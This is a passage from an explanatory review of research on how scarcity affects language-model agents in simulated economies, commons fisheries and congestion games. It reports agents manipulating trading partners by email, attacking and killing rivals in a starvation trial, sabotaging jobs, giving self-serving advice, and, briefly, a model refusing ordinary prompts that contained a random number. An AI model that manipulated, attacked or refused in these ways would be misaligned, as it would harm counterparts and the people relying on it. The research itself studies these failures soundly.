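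The ornithologists Frank Gill and Larry Wolf reported in 1975 how much energy golden-winged sunbirds in Kenya use and save by defending flowers. The birds drink nectar, and some chase intruders away from a patch of flowers. A sunbird uses about 400 calories an hour when perching, 1,000 when feeding and 3,000 when chasing. (These are small calories, each a thousandth of the unit on food labels.) Flowers in a guarded patch hold more nectar because fewer birds drain them, so the owner needs less time to feed. A bird meets its daily needs in 4 hours of feeding when each flower holds 2 microlitres of nectar, and in 2.7 hours when each holds 3.

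If guarding raises the nectar from 2 microlitres to 3, the bird feeds for 1.3 hours less and can perch instead, which saves 1.3 × (1,000 − 400) = 780 calories. Chasing intruders takes about 0.28 hours (17 minutes) a day and uses 0.28 × (3,000 − 400) = 728 calories more than perching. Guarding leaves the bird 52 calories better off, so it is only just worthwhile.

The same figures give a rough idea of what happens in richer and poorer patches. The table assumes that guarding always raises the nectar by half and takes 17 minutes a day, and that the bird has 12 hours of daylight.

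| Nectar per flower without guarding | Hours of feeding without guarding | Hours of feeding with guarding | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 microlitres | 32 | 21.3 | Leave |
| 1 microlitre | 8 | 5.3 | Guard |
| 2 microlitres | 4 | 2.7 | Guard, for a small gain |
| 4 microlitres | 2 | 1.3 | Share |

In the poorest patch, the bird would starve even if it kept every rival out, so guarding gains it nothing. In the richest, guarding saves about 400 calories but uses 728. Guarding is worthwhile only between these extremes, where there is enough nectar to live on but not so much that losing some hardly matters. This range also depends on the number of intruders, because a patch that attracts more of them takes longer to guard.

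Defendability could explain why some aggression appears only once food is less scarce. A starving agent in *TerraLingua* needs its turns to find food, while a well-fed one can use a few to steal or make threats. But the principle does not fully explain the result. Evenly spread food is usually harder to guard than food in patches, so territorial behaviour should have been more common in the standard world, where the food was concentrated. And if food were plentiful enough, guarding it would be a waste of time.

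The two starving agents had no food to guard. The only energy either could gain was the other's, and taking it used neither energy nor a move. Attacking was therefore worthwhile, even though a sunbird would not defend an empty patch.

### Half as many jobs

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) runs five small language models as agents in a simulated economy for up to 30 days. Each day an agent can attempt one job, give energy to another agent or do nothing. The jobs are exam questions, and a correct answer earns 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, depending on difficulty. Agents that solve the same job split the reward. Each fragment of text a model generates uses energy in proportion to the square root of the model's size, so a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) uses 1.5 times as much per fragment as one with 4 billion. An agent that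 runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates some.

The researchers instructed these agents to survive and to maximise either their own energy or the group's. The experiment therefore cannot show whether agents compete without being asked, but it shows how agents with a reason to compete respond to a smaller supply. The researchers cut the number of jobs per day from 12 to 6 and expected the agents to struggle.

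Shortening the list of jobs had mixed effects. When each agent worked for itself, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 days with either list. With the shorter list, one of the two larger models lasted 9.2 days on average instead of 14.0, but the other lasted 7.2 instead of 5.2. When the agents worked for the group, two of the small models went from earning less energy than they spent to earning more. Hansen and colleagues cautiously suggest that agents may need less thought to choose from a shorter list. They ran each version only five times, and the results varied widely between runs.

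Agents chose the same job as another agent more often when there were fewer jobs. Self-interested agents did so 12.8 times per run with 12 jobs and 17.2 times with 6, while the figure for agents working for the group rose from 8.6 to 10.0. Removing the daily discussion but keeping all 12 jobs had a larger effect on self-interested agents, who then chose the same job 21 times per run.

Halving the number of jobs to six still left enough for all five agents, since each could attempt only one a day. This may partly explain why the cut had mixed effects. Well-paid work was scarce, however, as only two of the six jobs paid 800 units.

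In a separate test with 12 jobs, an agent could spend 10 units to make one job worthless to everyone. Only one of the five models did this, four times in all, and only when it was working for itself. This is weak evidence that the agents were peaceful, because an agent trying to maximise its own energy had little reason to sabotage a job. Sabotage used up the agent's action for the day and destroyed the reward without giving it to the agent. The researchers did not test sabotage with six jobs.

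During the daily discussion, agents recommended a job to each member of the group. Self-interested agents more often recommended the same job to several others while planning to do a different one themselves. This advice could leave the others splitting one reward, though it may sometimes have resulted from careless planning.

### Vending machines running low

A trader that is short of stock may depend on the agents it competes with. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied this in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which language-model agents, usually four, each run a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The agents share a location and its customers, and each is scored on its own profit. They buy stock from outside suppliers but can also trade goods and money with each other by email. The agents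 were instructed to run the business profitably, and the instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception.

Li and colleagues collected 2,583 emails from 20 simulated years and 13 models. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge whether each email contained a threat, manipulation or an attempt to fix retail prices, and a program to check factual claims against the simulation's records. They call an email "misaligned" if it failed either check, and 12.6% did.

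Agents sent misaligned emails more often when their stock was in the lowest quarter of levels within a run. The researchers reported an *odds ratio* of 1.58, with a 95% interval from 1.09 to 2.29. The odds are the chance that an email is misaligned divided by the chance that it is not, and the ratio compares the odds at low stock with the odds at other times. If 10% of emails were misaligned at other times, a ratio of 1.58 would mean about 15% were misaligned at low stock.

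The result weakened when other models judged the emails, falling to 1.36 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.31 with GPT-5.6 Terra. Both intervals included 1, which would mean no difference. Counting only the emails that all three judges flagged, it was 1.10, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.70. The result remained statistically significant when two of the three judges were enough to flag an email, and when the researchers compared each agent with itself at different times. The link between low stock and misaligned emails is plausible, but it depends a good deal on how the emails are judged.

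Low stock was associated much more strongly with manipulation than with false claims. Manipulation here means pressure or misleading presentation that isn't demonstrably false, such as inventing urgency or presenting unfair terms as generous. In an exploratory analysis, the odds ratio was 8.61 for manipulation (interval 2.60 to 39.15) and 1.07 for false claims. The wide interval for manipulation suggests that there were few cases. Li and colleagues cannot tell whether agents misled others to obtain goods or were too busy to check their facts. The difference between the odds ratios favours the first explanation, since careless agents should have made more false claims. However, the judges agreed least about which messages were manipulative.

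In this case, the agent needs a trading partner's goods, and the scarcity is local because outside suppliers can eventually refill the machine. An agent that drove its partner out of business would lose a source of stock. It does better to keep trading with the partner and exploit it, so the shortage encourages manipulation more than attempts to eliminate the other agent.

Recent misaligned emails from the other agent predicted a misaligned email more strongly than low stock did. The odds ratio was 1.65 if at least one of the other agent's previous five emails was misaligned, and this result also held up better under the researchers' checks. Falling revenue had no detectable effect, though only 196 emails came with enough history to test it. These are all correlations, because the researchers didn't assign shortages to agents at random.

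### A drive, a story or a prompt

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks in their starvation trial as evidence of "genuine survival instincts", which they believe language models absorb from human writing. An agent with a task has a reason to stay alive until it finishes, but these two agents had none, so any wish to survive must have come from something other than a task.

In another experiment, they told agents to fetch treasure and put a strip of lethal poison in the way. GPT-4o, which had attacked most often, obeyed in only a third of its trials, compared with all of them when the path was safe. A survival drive would explain both its attacks and its refusals. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which killed its neighbour in half of the starvation trials, headed into the poison every time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku gave away scarce energy but usually refused to cross the poison. If these models have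 a survival drive, a simple order or a needy neighbour can override it.

The attacks might instead be imitation. Human writing contains many stories in which starving people turn on one another, and a model trained on them may continue a similar description in the same way. This account overlaps with the first, because both attribute the behaviour to training text, but wording should matter more if the model is imitating stories. GPT-4o attacked much less when the prompt called the trial a game, although the food, energy and consequences were unchanged. Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that its aggression had been real rather than strategic play. The changed wording could equally have led the model to continue a different kind of story, and with so few trials the drop may partly be chance.

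The wording of the instructions may also have encouraged violence. The researchers told agents that they could "attack and kill" others, and asked them at every step whom, if anyone, they wanted to attack. Preliminary tests with milder verbs produced similar behaviour, but the researchers kept attack as an option. GPT-4o attacked and GPT-4.1 did not, although both received the same prompt, so differences in training probably explain the contrast. *TerraLingua* attributes the rarity of conflict among its agents to training in which people's ratings steer a model towards cooperative answers.

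The vending-machine emails are harder to explain as attempts to survive. The agents were running a business, and one that was short of stock could make more money by manipulating a partner. The increase in manipulation was modest, so most emails from agents with little stock were probably harmless.

A better experiment would change the numbers and the wording separately. Researchers could keep the same description and vary the food from none to plenty, or make an attack use up a move, to see whether agents respond to what they stand to gain. They could then keep the numbers fixed and replace "energy", "die" and "kill" with neutral terms such as "credits", "stop" and "remove". Scarcity would be a good explanation for the attacks if they depended mainly on the food supply and on whether attacking used up a move. If the attacks largely disappeared under the neutral wording, the agents would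 have been responding more to the description of a famine than to the shortage itself.

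## A shared stock that runs down

In Gathering, the researchers decided in advance how scarce the apples would be. A stock that regrows can instead become scarce because its users harvest it, even if there was enough for everyone at the start. This form of emergent scarcity is called *depletion*. For example, fish caught this month cannot breed, so there are fewer to catch next month. Crowding on a shared machine is different because all the machine's hours are available again the next night, however many agents wanted them before.

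### Five fishers and one lake

Suppose a lake can hold 100 tons of fish. Once a month, each of five fishers decides how much to catch, and the fish that remain then double in number, up to the lake's limit. If each fisher catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so the fishers can go on like this forever. If each tries to catch 12 tons, the lake is empty in three months:

| Month | Fish at the start | Fish wanted | Fish left | Fish after doubling |
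|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

For two months, the lake holds more than the fishers want, so each gets the full 12 tons a month. In the third month they together want 60 tons, but only 40 remain. Each fisher gets an average of 32 tons over the three months, compared with 120 over a year at 10 tons a month.

A fisher can still gain from catching more than 10 tons. If the five catch 10 tons each, the 50 tons left in the lake grow to 100 by next month. If one of them catches an extra ton, the 49 tons left grow to only 98. If all five share that two-ton loss equally, the fisher who took the extra ton is 0.6 tons ahead, and the other four are each 0.4 tons behind.

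Someone fishing alone who takes an extra ton now loses two tons next month. If two people fish the same lake, they split that loss, so the one who takes the extra ton breaks even. With three or more, that person gains more than they lose, because the others bear more of the loss.

The group can repair the damage by catching 48 tons the next month instead of 50. If they keep catching 50, the shortfall caused by the one extra ton in the first month doubles every month. The stock goes from 100 tons to 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and then 36, so in the seventh month there are not enough fish to catch 50 tons.

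Catching less than 50 tons brings no benefit either. If the group took 40 tons from a full lake, the remaining 60 would double to 120, but the lake holds only 100. The fishers therefore share an interest in keeping their total catch at 50 tons, but each wants a larger share of it.

### Language models as fishers

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave this lake to groups of five language-model agents in a simulation called GovSim. The agents in each group ran on the same model, and their instructions explained the rules and told them to earn as much as they could over the long run. They chose their catches privately, learned what everyone had caught and then talked. If their combined catches would have exceeded the stock, the simulation divided the fish at random. A run lasted up to 12 months and ended early if the stock fell below 5 tons.

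Eight of the models emptied the lake in the first month of every run. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo kept fish in it for the full year in all five of their runs. GPT-4o's agents did so partly by catching much less than they could have, averaging 71 tons each out of a possible 120.

The models did worse in two other settings, in which shepherds shared a pasture and factory owners polluted a river. GPT-4o had the best survival rate, but its groups lasted the full year in only 53.3% of runs across the three settings. GPT-4-turbo never preserved the pasture, although the grass doubled exactly as the fish did. The incentives were the same, so greed doesn't explain the difference well. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture was harder because agents had to reason about both sheep and grass.

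A second test also suggests that many agents failed to work out what would happen to the stock. The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory stating the largest catch per person that would not shrink the stock if everyone took it. Groups then lasted about four months longer on average. Claude 3 Haiku's agents had emptied the lake in the first month of every run, but with the added sentence they kept it stocked for the full year every time. The sentence did not change anyone's payoffs. It may have helped with the arithmetic or given the agents an obvious limit to agree on.

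Piatti and colleagues also found that the four most successful models over-used the resource by 22% more when their agents could not talk. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a catch at or below the sustainable limit. Only about 1% of remarks fell into a category that covered punishing others and excusing one's own behaviour.

The researchers also added a newcomer to an established group of GPT-4o agents and told it to make money and not to care whether any fish were left. The survival rate across the three settings fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, though in at least one run the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

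Most of these groups ruined their resource without any conflict in the narrow sense. The agents had no weapons, but taking too many fish harms the other fishers, whether or not anyone intends it.

### An energy reserve that empties late

GovSim's agents date from 2024, and all of them began with plenty of fish. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and varied how fast the resource regrew, to find out when over-use begins. Four copies of one model played small electricity producers sharing a reserve. Each had to keep its own electricity running and was 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) short per round after using its own supply, so the four together needed 11 kWh per round.

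The reserve could hold 60 kWh at first and started half full. If S is the amount in the reserve, K its capacity and r a growth rate, it regrew by rS(1 − S/K) each round. This formula is common in fishery models. Regrowth is zero when the reserve is empty or full, and it peaks at rK/4 when the reserve is half full. The researchers changed r and kept the demand the same:

| Demand divided by peak regrowth | Peak regrowth per round | Average shortfall below half full |
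|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 kWh | 0% |
| 1.0 | 11 kWh | 0 to 0.5% |
| 1.1 | 10 kWh | 13 to 36% |
| 1.2 | 9.17 kWh | 39 to 58% |

The ranges cover three models, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. All three preserved the reserve while regrowth could keep up with demand, but overdrew it once demand was even 10% above the peak.

A small gap between demand and regrowth widens as the stock falls. In the scarcest condition, a half-full reserve regrows by 9.17 kWh, which is 1.83 kWh less than the agents need. When it is a quarter full, it regrows by 6.87 kWh, more than 4 kWh less than they need. At first the stored energy covers the gap, so agents can get everything they ask for while the reserve runs down.

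In that condition, 29 of the 30 runs ended with an effectively empty reserve. The agents then had to buy electricity from the public grid, and 93 to 99% of what they bought came in the second half of the 24 rounds. Total purchases averaged 17 to 40 kWh, depending on the model. This is a fairly small part of the 264 kWh they needed from the reserve over a run, but it leaves out any electricity they saved by switching things off.

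The agents could have avoided running out by switching off more of their flexible equipment or putting more of their daytime surplus into the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a planner acting for all four would have preserved the reserve. Even four purely selfish agents would have preserved it with a discount factor of 95%, at which electricity ten rounds ahead counts for about 60% as much as electricity now. With a discount factor of 90%, at which it counts for about 35% as much, the selfish agents drained the reserve much as the language models did.

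Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the depletion. The models behaved as if they were impatient, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that poor planning, a limited understanding of how the reserve regrew or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. Letting the models reason for longer helped Gemini a lot but didn't help the other two.

The agents also could not have organised a limit on what each took, because they could not talk to each other or see what the others had drawn. An agent that found the reserve empty therefore could not tell who had emptied it.

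### Starving beside a lake full of fish

A group can also be too careful. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, built a fishery in which every agent has to eat a fixed amount each round and starves if its savings run out. They did not tell the agents how catches would affect earnings or the stock, partly so that the models couldn't rely on strategies from their training data. Some agents began with a generous norm, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and others with a selfish one, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". Each round, the agents voted on a norm for the whole group.

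In a harsh environment, where fish bred slowly, groups running on larger models tended to last longer if they began with generous norms. Groups running on smaller models soon collapsed whichever norms they had. In a rich environment, where fish bred three times as fast, groups running on smaller models tended to do better with selfish norms. Those with generous norms sometimes caught so little that an agent starved, which ended the run.

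Those agents went hungry because their rule suited a poorer lake, not because fish were scarce. The lake held more than they were trying to catch. Many of the larger models' groups in the rich environment were also slow to adjust. GPT-4o's agents hardly changed their target over a run, and their groups lasted about 30 of a possible 50 rounds. DeepSeek-R1's agents revised their target early, later raised it cautiously, and often reached the final round.

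The evidence about starting norms is weaker than the evidence about models. Each condition had only ten runs. In the rich environment, the starting norm explained about 2% of the variation in how long groups lasted, while the choice of model explained 28%.

Gupta and colleagues also tested which part of the set-up helped groups last longer. Groups that could vote on a norm, but not see how successful neighbours had behaved, lasted 27 rounds on average. Groups that could see their neighbours but not vote lasted 18, and groups that could do neither lasted 16. Copying a successful neighbour can be bad for the lake, because the most successful fisher in the short run may be over-fishing.

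### Fighting that saved the apples

Unlike these fishers and electricity producers, the learning agents in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* could remove a rival, by tagging it out of their shared orchard for 25 steps. At each step, a picked apple had a 10% chance of growing back if there were five or more other apples within two squares, 5% if there were three or four, 1% if there were one or two, and zero if there were none. A patch that the agents stripped completely therefore stayed bare until the next game.

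The agents went through three phases as they learned. In the first, which lasted roughly 900 games, they wandered, picked apples they came across and soon stopped tagging. Total harvests were close to the highest they would reach.

Then the agents became good at finding apples and depleted the orchard. At the low point, they stripped it bare about halfway through each game and collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random, which left all of them worse off.

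The third phase began after about 1,500 games. The agents started tagging each other again now that apples were very scarce, and with more learning they did so even when apples were more plentiful. The harvest still recovered to slightly above its original level, because players who were out of the game could not pick apples. The same thing would happen on the lake if the fishers drove one of the five away. Four fishers catching 12 tons each take 48 tons, which the lake can replace.

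When the researchers disabled tagging, the agents often ran out of apples before the end of the game. In this game, over-use created scarcity, scarcity led to fighting, and fighting reduced the over-use. But the agents fought more than was needed to preserve the apples. Late in training, an agent did better by tagging, whatever the others did, yet the group's harvest would have been largest if seven of the players had not tagged.

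In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and picked the apples there slowly enough for them to grow back. Picking too many would have reduced only its own later harvest. The other eleven stripped most of the rest of the map, and each collected fewer apples than the tagging agent did.

In a third experiment, all twelve agents could tag, and walls divided the maps into regions. Harvests were more unequal where a region had a single entrance, since one agent could guard it and keep the apples for itself. The first agent to learn this eventually lost its lead if the regions were otherwise alike, but the others never caught up if one region was richer than the rest.

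### Hardin's pasture and a real one

The biologist Garrett Hardin made the logic of depletion famous in a 1968 essay, *The Tragedy of the Commons*. He imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal gets all the profit from it, while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing. Each herder therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin's two main solutions were to divide the resource into private property and to have an authority restrict its use.

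The political scientist Elinor Ostrom thought Hardin had left out a third option, in which the people who share a resource manage it themselves. Hardin's herders never talk, make rules or watch each other, but people who share real pastures often do all three. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that managed shared land and water for centuries without dividing them up or handing them to the state.

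One of her cases was Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps that the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied. The villagers owned their hay meadows privately but shared the high summer pasture. In 1483 they formed an association to regulate it, and a 1517 rule barred villagers from sending up more cows than they could feed through the winter. Winter feed came from the private meadows, so nobody could crowd the pasture by buying extra cows for the summer. Outsiders who bought land in the village got no right to graze animals on the shared pasture.

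The rule was easy to enforce. The cows went up the mountain together, and the villagers counted them then because each family's share of the summer's cheese depended on how many it had sent. A local official fined anyone who exceeded the limit and kept half of the money, which gave him an incentive to catch violations. The system was not equal, since families with more hay could send more cows, but the villagers had chosen the limit themselves and could check whether others kept to it.

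Ostrom compared communities that had lasted with others that had failed, and identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and users' benefits are in proportion to what they contribute.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
- The people who monitor use are users themselves or answer to the users.
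- A first offence brings a small penalty, and repeated or serious offences bring larger ones.
- Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
- The government accepts their right to organise.
- If the resource is large, local groups belong to wider ones, much as states that share a river may sign a treaty over it.

Several of these conditions deal with the fisher's temptation to take an extra ton. Boundaries keep newcomers from taking the fish that others leave behind. Monitoring and penalties reduce the gain from cheating and reassure honest users that they are not holding back for nothing. In a simpler version of their fishery, where agents followed fixed rules instead of using language models, Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment after 15 rounds. Cooperation soon faded and the fish stock ran down faster.

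Ostrom also described users who failed to organise. In Turkish fisheries such as Bodrum's, groups with different boats and interests never agreed on effective limits. Her case studies weren't controlled experiments, so the communities that kept to their rules for centuries may have had other advantages, such as stable membership. But in 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies of shared resources and found good support for her conditions.

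Hardin later conceded that he should have written about an "unmanaged" commons. His argument still applies to a resource that anyone can use and nobody monitors, such as the lake in the example. It does not follow that people who share a resource are bound to ruin it, or that they need an owner or a government to stop them.

### Agents that can vote each other out

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let GovSim's fishers write laws as short computer programs, which the simulation enforced if a majority voted for them. A law could limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel a member. Each of the five agents needed 7 tons a month, and any that could not cover this from its catch or savings dropped out for good. Rehm counted a run as a success if it lasted 12 months and nobody starved, even if the group had expelled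 someone.

Lawmaking seemed to help when the lake could replace 50 tons a month and the group needed only 35. The success rate rose from 52.5% (21 of 40 runs) to 75% (30 of 40). This result is only suggestive, because it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for testing several outcomes.

In the harshest version, the lake's capacity shrank until it could replace only 28 tons a month, enough for four agents but not five. Only one of the 40 groups with laws succeeded, and none of the groups without laws did. Limiting catches could not feed all five agents, so they needed either savings or fewer members.

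Expelling a member is conflict in the narrow sense, and the agents often proposed it. Across all versions of the lake, about 17% of proposed laws would have expelled a member named on the ballot, but only 1.6% of those passed. The proposals also tended to expel more agents than seemed mathematically necessary. In the harshest version, 91 of the 118 such laws would have expelled two or more agents at once, often including the agent that proposed the law.

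The reluctance depended heavily on how the ballot presented the choice. Rehm took one expulsion law and changed when it would take effect. Agents voted for it 8% of the time when it would expel someone immediately and the ballot named the victim, and 55% of the time when it would expel someone in a later month and the ballot gave no name. Two-thirds mentioned the expulsion when explaining their vote, so most understood what they were approving.

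Allowing the agents to reason at length raised the success rate in the harshest version from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all 11 successful groups had reduced their membership. Giving the group a shared fund of 100 tons from outside the lake at the start raised the rate by the same amount, but ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. The shrunken lake fell 7 tons a month short, so the fund could cover the gap for 14 months, longer than the game lasted. Agents had to pass a law to share out the fund, and many groups failed to do so in time, but agents with the fund almost stopped proposing to expel anyone.

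## Agents choosing the same server or slot at the same time

Agents can harm each other by choosing the same server at the same time, even if its capacity renews every round and so cannot be used up like the fish in a lake. This is called *congestion*. Some agents then go without, sometimes while there is room elsewhere, even if no agent wants another to fail.

### The El Farol problem

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes the best-known model of congestion, the *El Farol problem*, named after a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide separately whether to go to the bar. Each prefers to go if fewer than 60 people come and to stay home otherwise. They know how many came in past weeks but cannot consult each other. A forecast that everyone shares turns out to be wrong. If all 100 expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, and if they all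 expect a crowd, nobody goes.

Arthur simulated the problem by giving each person a random handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person followed whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating but averaged 60. The result depended on people having different forecasts, because if every rule had predicted a quiet night, all 100 would have gone every week.

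In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 language-model agents around a simulated bar that became too crowded above 60% attendance. The agents developed a motivation to go to the bar and began to decide as a group, but they did not fully solve the problem.

### Nine jobs and eight places

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave a similar problem to groups of 16 language-model agents. Each agent had one job to finish within four rounds. In each round it could send the job to server A or server B, or wait. A server with too many requests chose among them by lottery, and the agents it rejected could try again. The agents could not communicate, and they were told to complete their own jobs.

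In one version, A could process six jobs a round and B two, and the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 12 groups running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna moved back and forth in the same way:

| Round | Sent to A | Sent to B | Completed | Jobs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

Together the servers could process eight jobs a round, so two rounds would have been enough for all 16. The groups finished sooner when they could not see the request counts, because rejected agents then mostly tried A again instead of all moving to B.

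In the main experiment, A was out of service for the first two rounds and then recovered. The agents' status report was always two rounds old, so it still listed A as unavailable after the recovery. In a controlled test with Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, no agent tried A unless the instructions explained that it might recover. With this explanation and a more detailed status report, 58% of Luna's agents and 99% of Haiku's tried A. Without the explanation, A's six places went unused while the agents competed for the two places at B.

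Ezaki and colleagues then fixed what happened in the first three rounds, so that every group entered the last round in the same position. Nine jobs remained, A could take six and B two, and a shared record showed that A had just completed a job. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is min(m, 6) + min(b, 2), where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers:

| Choose A | Choose B | Jobs completed |
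|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |

With nine jobs and eight places, at least one job had to fail whatever the agents chose. If all nine choose A, three fail and B's two places stay empty. Each agent then has a 6 in 9 chance of success, or about 67%. An agent that switched to B alone would be certain to succeed and would raise the other agents' chances to 6 in 8, or 75%. Any one agent could therefore have done better for itself by leaving A, so greed doesn't explain a crowd there.

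Four of the five models (Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5) still sent nearly every valid request to A and completed about six jobs. The fifth, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, used both servers but sent about two-thirds of its requests to the smaller one and completed only 4.9.

### The same input and different numbers

The nine agents in a group ran on the same model and received the same text, so each had the same probability of choosing A. When that probability is close to 100%, all nine usually choose A. The group could have done better if each agent had independently chosen A with probability 74%. It would then have completed 7.40 jobs on average, the most possible when agents choose independently with the same probability.

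Selfish agents could have come close to this figure. At a probability of about 81%, an agent has the same chance of success at either server, so it gains nothing by changing its choice. A group choosing this way would complete 7.29 jobs on average, about a tenth of a job less than the best result for independent agents. The groups that crowded into A lost more than a job because their members did not vary their choices, rather than because they were selfish.

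Ezaki and colleagues had not told the agents that nine jobs remained. When they told Haiku and Luna this, Haiku still chose A every time. Luna chose A more often with one layout of the status report and less often with the other.

The researchers next added a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's input, without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. The table gives the average number of jobs completed:

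| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Giving agents different numbers helped Sol and Gemini a good deal, although the share of agents choosing A was almost the same as with shared numbers. Sol's agents appeared to choose based on whether their number was above or below a threshold. In a related test, they always chose A if their number was below 0.7, and chose B two-thirds of the time if it was higher. Agents with different numbers therefore split between the servers, but when a group shared a high number, most of its agents could choose B. This happened in seven of Sol's 24 groups, which completed only two to four jobs each.

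The method did not work for every model. Haiku ignored the numbers, and in another test Opus refused to answer a third of the time when its input included such a number. Haiku did spread its requests when Ezaki and colleagues told it to choose B if its number was below 0.22 and A otherwise. Haiku and Sol both followed this rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. The number of agents that go to each server still depends on chance, however. All eight places are filled only if two or three of the nine agents choose B, which happens about half the time under this rule, so filling them reliably requires someone to assign the places.

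Agents can sometimes crowd into one server without waste. Ezaki and colleagues tested two such cases with Luna and Haiku. In one, only six jobs remained, and server A could take them all. In the other, nine jobs remained with two rounds left, so A could process six and then the other three. Once the agents knew that A was working, neither model lost a job by crowding there.

### How many places for seven agents

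In Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, seven agents share a resource that can serve between one and six of them per round. If more agents try to use it than it can serve, the round is an *overload*. An agent gains a point for trying when there is room or for holding back during an overload, and otherwise loses a point. Johnson, a physicist, compared five levels of sophistication:

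1. Each agent flips a weighted coin, trying with probability C/7, where C is the capacity.
2. All the agents use the same model and adjust their behaviour through experience.
3. The agents use different models but do not learn.
4. The agents use different models and learn.
5. The agents use different models, learn and form groups.

When the resource had room for fewer than about half of the agents, the coin-flippers caused the fewest overloads and the second-level agents caused the most. When it had room for more than about 60% of them, agents at the two highest levels almost never overloaded it. Johnson concludes that sophistication tends to do harm when resources are scarce and good when they are plentiful, with the change at about one place for every two agents.

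The overload rates for the coin-flippers can be checked by hand. With two places, each of the seven agents tries with probability 2/7. The chance that nobody tries is (5/7)⁷, or 9.5%, and the chances that exactly one or two try are 26.6% and 31.9%. These add up to 68%, so the other 32% of rounds are overloaded. With five places, each agent tries with probability 5/7. An overload then requires six or seven agents to try, which happens 26.6% + 9.5% = 36% of the time. The extra places do not make overloads less likely, because each agent tries more often when there are more places.

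The next table compares these coin-flippers with agents that toss a fair coin, and so try half the time whatever the capacity:

| Places | Overload with probability C/7 | Overload with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coin also does worse than the weighted coin with up to three places and better with four or more. A crossover near half therefore doesn't require sophisticated agents. It happens whenever one group adjusts its demand to the capacity and the other tries for a place about half the time.

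Johnson's more sophisticated agents were probably close to the second kind. Each model read a list of recent demand, such as "3,1,2,4,", and assigned probabilities to the next digit. A separate program, which knew the capacity, used these probabilities to calculate the chance f that there would be room. The agent then tried with probability pf + (1 − p)(1 − f), where p was its tendency to follow the forecast rather than do the opposite. If f is 70%, an agent tries 70% of the time when p = 1 and 30% of the time when p = 0.

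At levels four and five, the agents' starting values of p were evenly spaced from 0 to 1. If all seven made the same forecast, their probabilities of trying would average 50%, so an average of 3.5 agents would try per round whatever the capacity. The values changed as the agents learned, but Johnson found that at the fifth level only about three or four tried even when there was room for more. With a single place, these agents overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, close to the 94% for agents flipping a fair coin.

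Johnson also reports that some agents "profit significantly" under extreme scarcity. When there was only one place, a subset of the fifth-level agents won 84% of rounds. But the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, and in those rounds an agent could win only by staying away. Most of these wins therefore came from staying away rather than from using the resource.

The models were also very limited. With 124 to 410 million parameters, they were about the size of the original GPT-2 models from 2019, and they only predicted digits and did not reason about the other agents. Johnson argues that such small models suit cars and medical devices that must work without internet access. The groups at the fifth level did not form spontaneously either, because Johnson programmed agents to join others with similar values of p. Adding groups reduced overloads when places were scarce, because the agents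 were less likely to all move together.

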